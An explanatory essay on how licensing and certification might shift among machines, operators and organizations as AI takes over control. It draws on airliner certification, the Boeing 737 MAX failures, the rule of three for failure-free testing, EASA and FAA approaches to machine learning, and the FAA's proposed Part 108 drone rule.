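# Licensing the Machine, the Operator or the User When Control Shifts to AI

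## What a credential proves and who or what can hold one

A credential is a formal permission or attestation that an authority grants, after checking evidence, so that the holder may do something. Driver's licenses, airline operating certificates and aircraft type certificates are all credentials. The system developed around people at the controls, but software now does a growing share of their work, including driving taxis, flying drones, reading medical scans and carrying out multi-step office tasks. Regulators therefore have to decide who or what should hold the credential when control shifts from a person to software, and they have not all made the same choice.

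On an ordinary U.S. airline flight, the aircraft, the pilot and the airline each hold a separate credential. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* forbids anyone to operate an aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, to serve as an airman without an airman certificate, or to run an airline without an air carrier operating certificate. The same list covers airports and aviation fuel, but it does not mention passengers, who need no certificate.

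### Four possible holders

A machine approval covers a design or product, such as an aircraft type or a medical device. A company holds the approval, but the authority has checked the machine. An individual license belongs to one person who has passed tests, usually the individual operator, meaning the person at the controls. An organization license belongs to a company or institution and covers how it runs an activity. The user, who directs or receives the service without controlling it moment by moment, could also hold a credential. Users include passengers and people who type requests to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions.

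The word "operator" is confusing here because much of the law uses it for the company. In *Annex 6 — Operation of Aircraft* (2022), the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) standards for airlines, an air operator certificate authorizes "an operator" to carry out commercial flights. That operator is the airline, and the pilots appear separately as "licensed" crew members. American rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, also use the term "commercial operator". A glossary entry from Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC's *operator*, repeats an ICAO definition that covers a person, an organization or an enterprise. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "operator" even more broadly, as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so an importer who has never run the system counts as one. "Developer" is a safer term for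 the organization that builds an AI system, and "deploying organization" for the one that puts it to use and runs the service.

### The evidence behind each credential

For a machine, the evidence is design analysis and tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum standards, and it can require any tests it considers necessary. The type certificate covers the design, so nobody has to prove it again for each copy. A production certificate lets a factory build duplicates once the FAA finds that they will conform to the design. Each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate after an inspection confirms that it matches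 the type and is in condition for safe operation.

Pilots prove their competence by examination. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can issue an airman certificate only to an "individual" it finds qualified for the position and physically able to do its duties. The certificate can have an expiry date and require periodic examinations and tests of physical fitness. An examiner sees only a sample of the pilot's behavior: some hours of flying and a handful of simulated emergencies.

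For an airline, the evidence is closer to an audit. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to find, after an investigation, that the company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". Inspectors look at procedures such as training and maintenance more than at any one flight. The certificate lists the places and airways that the airline may serve. These are operating limits, the conditions and tasks for which a credential is valid. The other certificates have them too. For example, a pilot's certificate specifies the capacity in which the holder may serve.

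An audit of a company can partly replace a test of a machine. Since 2013, the law has let the FAA examine a design organization's engineering capabilities and safeguards, certify the organization, and then rely on its own findings that a design complies.

### Certifying equipment and qualifying people

Engineers often keep two verbs apart: they certify equipment and qualify people. Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, in *To Certify or Qualify AI*, set the two practices side by side for aviation. (Krueger flew Black Hawk helicopters for the US Army before turning to systems engineering.)

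| | Certifying an aircraft | Qualifying a pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | No renewal, as long as maintenance continues | Annual tests |
| Change | A major alteration needs new approval | The pilot's role may change, but nobody can objectively tell whether the pilot has |
| Testing | Covers every potential operating environment, on the expectation that operators stay inside the performance envelope | Covers a sample of infinitely many possible scenarios, to probe judgment and crew management |

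According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), certifying a tool confirms that its manufacturer has taken the steps needed against foreseeable risks, while certifying a person involves examining their understanding and skill, possibly continuously.

The two credentials also depend on each other. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation on US naval aviation, describes flight clearance as an engineering process for reducing risk, and the qualification of a military pilot as "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer trusts the pilot to decide well in abnormal conditions. But clearance is granted on the assumption that a qualified pilot will be flying, so taking the pilot out removes a premise of the machine's approval. In the flight tests the dissertation reports, an autonomous system completed a pilot's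 task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgment.

Mark Roboff, who chaired an international standards committee on AI in aviation, argued in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that AI should be qualified as pilots are, rather than certified. Examiners assess pilots through ground school and a check ride (a practical flying test), he pointed out, and would not know how to interpret readings of a pilot's neurons. Because neural networks are about as hard to interpret as brains, he proposed comparable steps for AI, namely checks that the training data represent the real world and demanding tests in simulators. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists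 do. They may well be right about trust, but a system can win public trust without having a low failure rate.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argued that software standards suit AI better than operator standards, at least in the near term, because operator standards were made for humans and transfer badly. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) helps to explain why. Examiners test some of a person's abilities and assume many others. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't ask whether the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. Anyone who adapts a license for software has to write down the assumed abilities as well as the tested ones, then find a way to assess both.

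### How software differs from a licensed person

One approval of driving software covers every copy, so an error in one copy is an error in all of them, whereas a human driver's bad habit is confined to that driver. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 instances of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). This was almost its whole US fleet. Federal regulators told ABC7 Los Angeles that every recalled car had the fault, though the reported incidents came from San Francisco and Phoenix (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported a further recall in November,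 after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix at that point and kept the cars off freeways.

Using identical copies of software also has an advantage. Lohn observes that differences among human operators give some protection against a failure across the whole fleet, but they also make it impractical for any authority to test every operator in depth. With software, examiners can devote all their effort to testing one holder, and a good repair reaches every copy.

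Mixing suppliers restores less of the diversity than one would hope, at least with language models, the systems behind most AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), synchronized failures under adversarial information pushed tracking error to five to seven times the level that noise alone produced. The size of that effect may not carry over to real markets, but the problem for credentials remains, because each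 model could pass its own audit even if the models were dangerous in combination.

Another difference is that a developer can replace the software in every vehicle overnight, leaving an approval based on evidence about a version no longer in use. People change slowly, through age, illness or lack of practice, and periodic examinations catch some of that. Aviation handles design changes with a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change relative to the original approval. For cars, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed a licensing test for the vehicle itself, with a new test after a software update. But updates also fix errors, and *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, records an objection that licensing could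 delay these fixes in products already in use.

The threat of sanctions also gives a human license holder a reason to act carefully. Before hiring a pilot, an American airline must check a federal database that includes failed practical tests and summaries of enforcement actions, so a pilot has a career at stake on every flight, as well as their own safety. Software has no career, money or reputation of its own, so fines and shame work only if they reach a person or company able to change the software or switch it off. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to present the credentials of a registered legal entity, an "A-corp", through which investigators could find the human principal. Businesses dealing with the agent would have to verify those credentials, much as banks verify their customers.

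### What a clean test record proves

How much testing would justify an approval? There is a simple bound for the best case, in which the system never fails a test. Suppose that it fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

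(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular serious complication and might conclude that it does not happen.

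After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%, so the system may still fail about once in every hundred trials. After 3 million trials without a failure, the bound is about one in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Safety-critical industries require more than that. The aviation standards that Lohn tabulates allow roughly one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk software and one in a billion hours for the most critical. Demonstrating the strictest level by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Machine approvals therefore depend heavily on design analysis, which is a problem for neural networks because their designers never wrote down the decisions an analyst would want to check.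 In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper on the similar difficulty of demonstrating safety through road testing, as an argument that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers will not be enough.

The two conditions on the trials are also demanding. A thousand robotaxis passing the same closed ramp with the same software are closer to one trial than a thousand. Miles on roads without closures provide no evidence about how the software handles closures. On a strict reading, a software update also resets n to zero, unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the tested behavior.

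By this arithmetic, a check ride of thirty maneuvers flown without a mistake would bound a pilot's error rate at only about 10%. We expect licensed pilots to do better than that because of their training records and long experience of how people who pass such tests go on to fly. Statisticians would call this an informative prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using one openly whenever the data contain no failures, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An informative prior may be justified for a new AI system too, but it should be based on the history of that system and similar ones, not simply borrowed from humans.

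### Permission before the act, liability after the harm

A credential is required before an act, while liability, the duty to pay or otherwise answer for damage, follows harm. NTIA treats AI licensing as certification that the law requires before release. It quotes the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which want companies to prove that their products are not harmful, instead of leaving victims and under-resourced agencies to prove that they are. It also reports that smaller firms worry mandatory licensing would protect companies already in the market.

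Checking beforehand is most justified when no payment could repair the damage, or when the damage would cost more than the company owns. Lohn notes that regulators can approve a few self-driving cars in a confined area and watch what happens, but that this works much less well for nuclear plants, where a single complete failure could do far more harm.

Liability can cover failures that an examination misses. A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail once in a hundred uses, and a developer who expects to pay for those failures has a reason to keep looking for faults after approval. Doctors, for example, pass examinations and are still liable for malpractice. Replacing one safeguard with the other is risky. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) raises the question of whether liability waivers would reduce the pressure to build safe vehicles and encourage manufacturers to game the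 safety standards. It also describes a case that neither safeguard settles easily, an accident in which nobody can tell whether the person, the system or both were at fault. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests combining the two through a credential whose holder would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for any AI-produced work they sign.

### When the human action disappears

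Individual licenses matter most where safety depends on a credited human action, which is something a person must do for the safety argument to hold, such as a pilot taking over when the automation fails. Nuclear regulators have a precise legal test for such actions. If software takes over the action, or a new design makes it unnecessary, does the credential for it disappear, move or stay?

The license requirement for human operators could disappear, since testing a skill that nobody uses protects no one. The naval dissertation suggests that the requirement would move instead, because somebody must still show that the decisions will be sound, and if no pilot makes them, the evidence has to come from the vehicle and its builders. *Assured Autonomy*, however, argues that even well-assured autonomy would not remove the need to license human operators in some way. The answer depends on what the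 person still has to do and whether anyone's safety depends on their doing it well.

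## Airliners: separate approvals for the aircraft, the pilot and the airline

Commercial aviation has combined machine approvals, individual licenses and organization licenses since the 1930s. Each covers part of the safety argument and relies on the others being sound, so an aircraft can be approved based on a mistaken assumption about pilots, as the Boeing 737 MAX was.

### What each certificate requires

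A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate and agrees with the agency on which rules the design must meet. For systems critical to safe flight, the manufacturer shows compliance mainly through a safety assessment, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, classify each failure by its effect, and show that the worse failures are rarer. On the scale commonly used for airliners, a "major" failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The design must also prevent any single fault from causing a catastrophe. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate.

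A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can instead apply for an amended type certificate, and the unchanged parts can often remain under older rules. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX. The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

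To build aircraft under a production certificate, the manufacturer needs a quality system that catches any departure from the approved design, and FAA inspectors audit that system. Each aircraft's airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance and obeys airworthiness directives, the FAA's binding orders to correct an unsafe condition.

Both pilots of a US airliner hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade. Candidates normally need 1,500 hours of flying and must pass a written and a practical test. To fly a 737, they also need a type rating, which is required for any jet and any aircraft above 12,500 pounds. Pilots earn it through training and a check ride in that type or an approved simulator. Airline pilots then take regular checks, and those who fail cannot fly passengers until they retrain and pass.

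An applicant for an air carrier certificate submits its manuals, training programs and maintenance arrangements, and names qualified people for posts such as chief pilot and director of safety. It must then show it can follow its own procedures, including on proving flights without paying passengers. The certificate comes with operations specifications, which list the aircraft, areas and kinds of flying the FAA has authorized.

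The FAA can withdraw any of these certificates under the same section of the U.S. Code. It may reinspect a holder at any time, then amend, suspend or revoke the certificate if safety requires it. An appeal by the holder to the NTSB normally puts the order on hold, but an emergency order takes effect at once. The agency very rarely suspends a type certificate. It did so for five weeks in 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago and 273 people died. For the MAX, it left the type certificate in force and issued an emergency order forbidding airlines to fly the aircraft. Regulators cannot suspend a foreign airline's certificate, but they can keep the airline out, as the European Union did with Indonesia's Lion Air from 2007 to 2016.

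### How the certificates depend on each other

When engineers assess an aircraft's safety for a type certificate, they can rely on pilots to correct some failures. They may classify a failure as less severe if a pilot could recognize and correct it, and a less severe failure needs less protection in the design. The NTSB notes that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume an appropriate pilot response partly on the condition that they had designed the controls and warnings to minimize crew errors.

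Pilot training depends on the aircraft's design. A group of FAA specialists called a Flight Standardization Board examines each new model and decides whether it needs its own type rating and how much training pilots need when they come from a similar model. Training levels run from A, which is little more than reading, to E, which is close to a full course on a new aircraft. Level B allows computer lessons without a simulator. Pilots get less training when the two models appear more alike. The airline must provide the required training, because its own certificate obliges it to run an approved training program.

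Many countries accept an American type certificate with limited checks of their own, but they train and license their own pilots. The manufacturer's assumptions about pilots therefore have to hold for crews all over the world. Dan Carey, then president of the union of American Airlines pilots, made this point to Congress after the MAX crashes, when some commentators were blaming foreign crews.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

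The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

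Boeing classified an unintended activation as "major", the mildest of the three grades above. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting power to the trim motor. Boeing's pilots tried this in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but the test did not include a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and messages about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once would affect a crew.

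Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an uncommanded activation within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

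In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its classification unchanged, but the House committee says Boeing failed to reevaluate the system and did no new analysis of single or multiple failures. The accounts are partly compatible, because a pilot in a simulator can judge how hard a malfunction is to handle without anyone analyzing what might cause it.

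Boeing wanted pilots to move from the NG to the MAX without simulator sessions, and its chief project engineer called Level B training a "design objective". A simulator requirement would have cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. The discount could have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it a "new function" might lead to more certification work and training. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

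**Company staff acting for the regulator.** Some of the people who could have warned the FAA worked for Boeing. Under the organization designation authorization program, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check on its behalf that designs comply with the rules. This is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency does not have the staff to check every detail of an airliner. But one of these representatives went along with the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted the concerns and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the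 representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some of these lapses broke no FAA rule or guidance, so the rules themselves may have been inadequate.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the trim motor. The captain's log entry did not mention the stabilizer movement or the switches that had stopped it. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

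On November 7 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual, listing the symptoms and instructing pilots to cut off the trim motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, a sensor reading went wrong shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. Flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches after MCAS activated a second time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored power to the trim motor. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

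The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had done so, and lifted the order 20 months later. The revised MCAS flight-control software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the crew can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now need simulator training before they fly the MAX.

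The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the agency to approve individual members of a company's delegated unit. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behavior. A Senate bill from February 2026 would have the FAA revise its delegation guidance to make certification more efficient. Congress.wiki's *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists weaker oversight among the risks.

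### Did the failure lie between two credentials?

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said in an agency statement that there was "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced. This suggests that the failure lay in the connection between the aircraft's approval and the pilots' training. The approval relied on pilots being trained, but they were trained on the claim that the aircraft was nearly the same as the previous model. The request to remove MCAS from the manual is good evidence for this reading, because the officials who handled it were judging a version of MCAS that Boeing had just replaced.

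The competing explanation is that the approval of the aircraft failed and the pilots' credentials had little to do with the crashes. Comparing the two sensors would by itself have prevented both crashes, whoever was flying, because their readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. In November 2018 the FAA in effect tried to fix the problem by instructing pilots, but the second crash followed. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the trim motor back on, against the FAA's instruction, but countering such a failure was not supposed to require exceptional skill or strength.

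The machine was defective and had to change, but its reliance on one sensor had been accepted because of an assumption about the pilots. Boeing could treat the failure as "major" only because it expected them to respond quickly and correctly. If it had assumed the ten-second response that its own test pilot called catastrophic, a single sensor would not have been acceptable. Nobody was required to check whether the pilots' training supported Boeing's assumption.

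The other certificates mattered less in these crashes. The FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair station that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and Lion Air's maintenance records had problems too. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical faults before its last flight, so poor maintenance is unlikely to explain both crashes.

Boeing also broke the rule that each aircraft must match its approved type. The design included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned a fix for 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. This probably mattered less than the reliance on a single sensor, because the FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety.

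The House report warrants some caution because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it and the Republican members called it partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. But its account of the ten-second test and the training goal rests largely on Boeing's documents and interviews with its managers. The NTSB, which is nonpartisan, found the same weakness in the assumptions about pilots.

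### Approving machine learning in aircraft

Engineers can read conventional software such as MCAS line by line, but they cannot read a neural network that way. Under aviation's software standards, developers are expected to trace code to requirements and, for the most critical software, to run tests that exercise every branch. The code that runs a neural network may have hardly any branches, so testers could cover all of it and still learn little about how the network would handle an unfamiliar input.

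The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", but industry experts in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* called the need for a whole new set of assurance methods a myth. They may disagree less than it seems, because engineers can still write requirements and assess hazards in the familiar way but need a different kind of evidence that a trained model meets the requirements.

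In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by what is left for the person to do. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decision-making | Decides and acts |
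| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

At Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's 2023 roadmap, there is still a licensed pilot, and regulators will rely on assumptions about that pilot when they approve the machine. The type rating may have to change, though, because supervising a system that makes decisions is a different skill from flying. The roadmap subdivides Level 3 according to whether a person can still override the system. At the most autonomous end, no pilot is available to correct the machine, so approval has to rest entirely on evidence about the aircraft and the organizations behind it.

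The formal rules have not got that far. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The specifications prepare for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June extends to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, even without final rules the agency was already applying its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one particular design. But its timeline puts fully autonomous airliners at around 2050, Weitering reported in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024).

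The 2026 conference paper from EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question would have been hard to answer well for MCAS in 2012, given the ten-second result. The paper also raises the question of who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer it.

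The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, sets no dates for the adoption of AI. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. According to Airways, an aviation magazine, the roadmap's principles include a distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters for a type certificate because an aircraft whose software kept learning would soon differ from the approved design and from other aircraft of the same type.

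Much of the technical detail will come from a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics. The committee, which began work in 2019, found no clear way to certify neural networks under the existing standards and hoped to have a new standard by autumn 2022. By August 2025 it had opened a draft for comment through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Further parts will take longer, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 for a study of how the standard would handle reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

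The draft is a process standard, so its evidence comes mainly from how a developer builds and checks a system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in work at GE Aerospace for the FAA, use an alternative called Overarching Properties, in which the developer argues directly that the specified behavior is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is probably the hardest to establish for a neural network, because nobody can identify which part of the network is extra.

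### A check ride for software

Mark Roboff, who chaired the joint committee, proposed testing AI much as examiners test pilots, with simulator tests as the check ride. In Aviation Week he presented this as a way to work with neural networks as they are, rather than wait for researchers to make them explainable.

Two faultless hours in a pilot's exam would provide almost no evidence about an AI system's rare failures. By the rule of three, a system that failed every 40 minutes on average would still pass about one time in twenty. Short tests are acceptable for human pilots partly because a second pilot sits beside them and there is a long record of past candidates, which software lacks. The FAA roadmap also says that AI should be treated as a tool and not as a human entity, which makes giving it a pilot's exam harder to justify.

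Simulation weakens the statistical objection, however. Evidence that a system meets the limit for a "major" failure would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a thousand simulated aircraft flying in parallel could complete in under two weeks. The limit for a catastrophic failure would take three billion hours, which a million simulated aircraft could complete in about four months. Computing power on that scale is expensive but conceivable.

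A simulator cannot test a scenario that nobody thought to include. Boeing's pilots flew the MCAS failure in a simulator and judged it manageable. More hours in that simulator would not have changed their judgment, because it moved the stabilizer without setting off the accompanying alarms.

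## Drones beyond the pilot's sight: dropping the pilot certificate

An airliner's approval assumes that licensed pilots will fly it. The FAA also licenses the people who fly small drones under its existing rule, Part 107. In August 2025, it proposed Part 108, which would not require anyone to hold a pilot certificate for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (FAA, 2025). A company would hold the main credential and decide which of its staff were competent. Part 108 was still a proposal in early December 2026.

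### What the remote pilot certificate proves

The FAA's Part 107 (Federal Register, 2016) covers drones under 55 pounds and puts a "remote pilot in command" in charge of each flight. Section 107.12, reprinted by the law firm Rupprecht Law, requires anyone handling the controls to hold a remote pilot certificate or be directly supervised by a certificate holder who can take over immediately. Applicants must be at least 16 and able to speak and understand English, according to the FAA's *Section 5. UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*.

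Applicants for a drone pilot certificate take a written test on regulations and basic aviation knowledge, but no flying test. The certificate proves much less than an airline pilot's, since its holder may never have flown a drone.

A pilot needs a waiver to fly a drone out of sight under Part 107. Delivery companies can instead work under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines, and farmers with heavy spraying drones need an exemption. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls this a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that has kept operations from growing. The FAA would stop granting these waivers once Part 108 replaced them.

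### Why the FAA would not require a pilot

The FAA gives its reasons in the preamble to its proposed rule, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The FAA observes that the pilot of a crewed aircraft controls the flight and is responsible for its safety. A drone has nobody on board to do this, and the industry has come to rely on technology instead. As drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The FAA would therefore reassign most of a pilot's functions to automated systems and shift some of the responsibility from individuals to organizations, under what it calls a "corporate responsibility model".

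Part 108's design rules would also require drones to have "simplified user interaction", which rules out a stick, yoke, throttle or joystick. The person supervising could use buttons or a touchscreen for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. Nobody could fly the drone by hand, so there would be no reason to test manual flying skill.

This is a good argument against requiring a traditional pilot's license, but it is weaker against the Part 107 certificate, which has never tested hand flying. That certificate tests knowledge of airspace and regulations, which somebody planning a ten-mile delivery still needs. The FAA answers that Part 107 serves mostly hobbyists and other individuals, who are less likely to know the rules unless they have to pass a test, whereas under Part 108 a company would have to train its staff in much the same topics. The employer would then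 check that knowledge instead of the government.

The argument also doesn't fit every flight the FAA would allow. Part 108's recreational permit would let a hobbyist fly one drone of up to 55 pounds as far as 10 nautical miles away. DroneXL reports that this permit would require no operations supervisor and no minimum experience. No company would take over the pilot's responsibility on these flights, and the person flying is the kind of individual for whom the FAA considers a test important under Part 107.

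The FAA individually licenses airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground without touching the controls. The people supervising drones under Part 108 would do a job closer to a dispatcher's than to a pilot's. The end of hand flying therefore does not by itself show that an individual license has no purpose. The FAA also has to show that companies can check competence well enough by themselves.

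### What replaces the certificate

Under the proposal, the operator, usually a company, would need one of two credentials. A permit, which the FAA expects to issue promptly, would cover lower-risk work. Each permit would last two years and cover one of eight kinds of operation, including package delivery, farming, surveying and flight testing. Higher-risk work, such as flying larger fleets or heavier drones, would require an operating certificate, which would be available for four of the eight kinds.

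| | Permit | Operating certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet for package delivery | Up to 100 active drones | No fixed limit |
| Drone weight for package delivery | Up to 55 pounds | Up to 110 pounds |
| Drone weight for surveying | Up to 110 pounds | Up to 1,320 pounds |
| Staff training | The company's own arrangements | A program that the FAA has accepted |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |
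| FAA scrutiny | Lighter | Detailed review, validation tests and closer oversight |

A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists it among the stricter duties of certificate holders, along with an accepted training program and validation tests. Permits and certificates both license the organization, but a permit involves much less evidence about it.

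Except for recreational flying, every company would need an operations supervisor, who would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all its drones. The wording closely follows the FAA's long-standing rule on the pilot in command. The supervisor would have a pilot's authority over the whole fleet without needing an FAA certificate, and the company would judge whether the supervisor's training, experience or expertise was sufficient.

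Flight coordinators would watch the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. They would need five hours of experience with the drone's make and model in the previous 12 months, supervised by another coordinator, the operations supervisor or someone else the company had designated. They would not need a medical certificate. The FAA would limit them to 14 working hours a day and 50 a week.

The government would still vet these people for security risks. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, supervisors, coordinators and some other staff could face watchlist checks, immigration checks and fingerprint-based criminal record checks. The government would leave it to employers to assess whether coordinators were competent.

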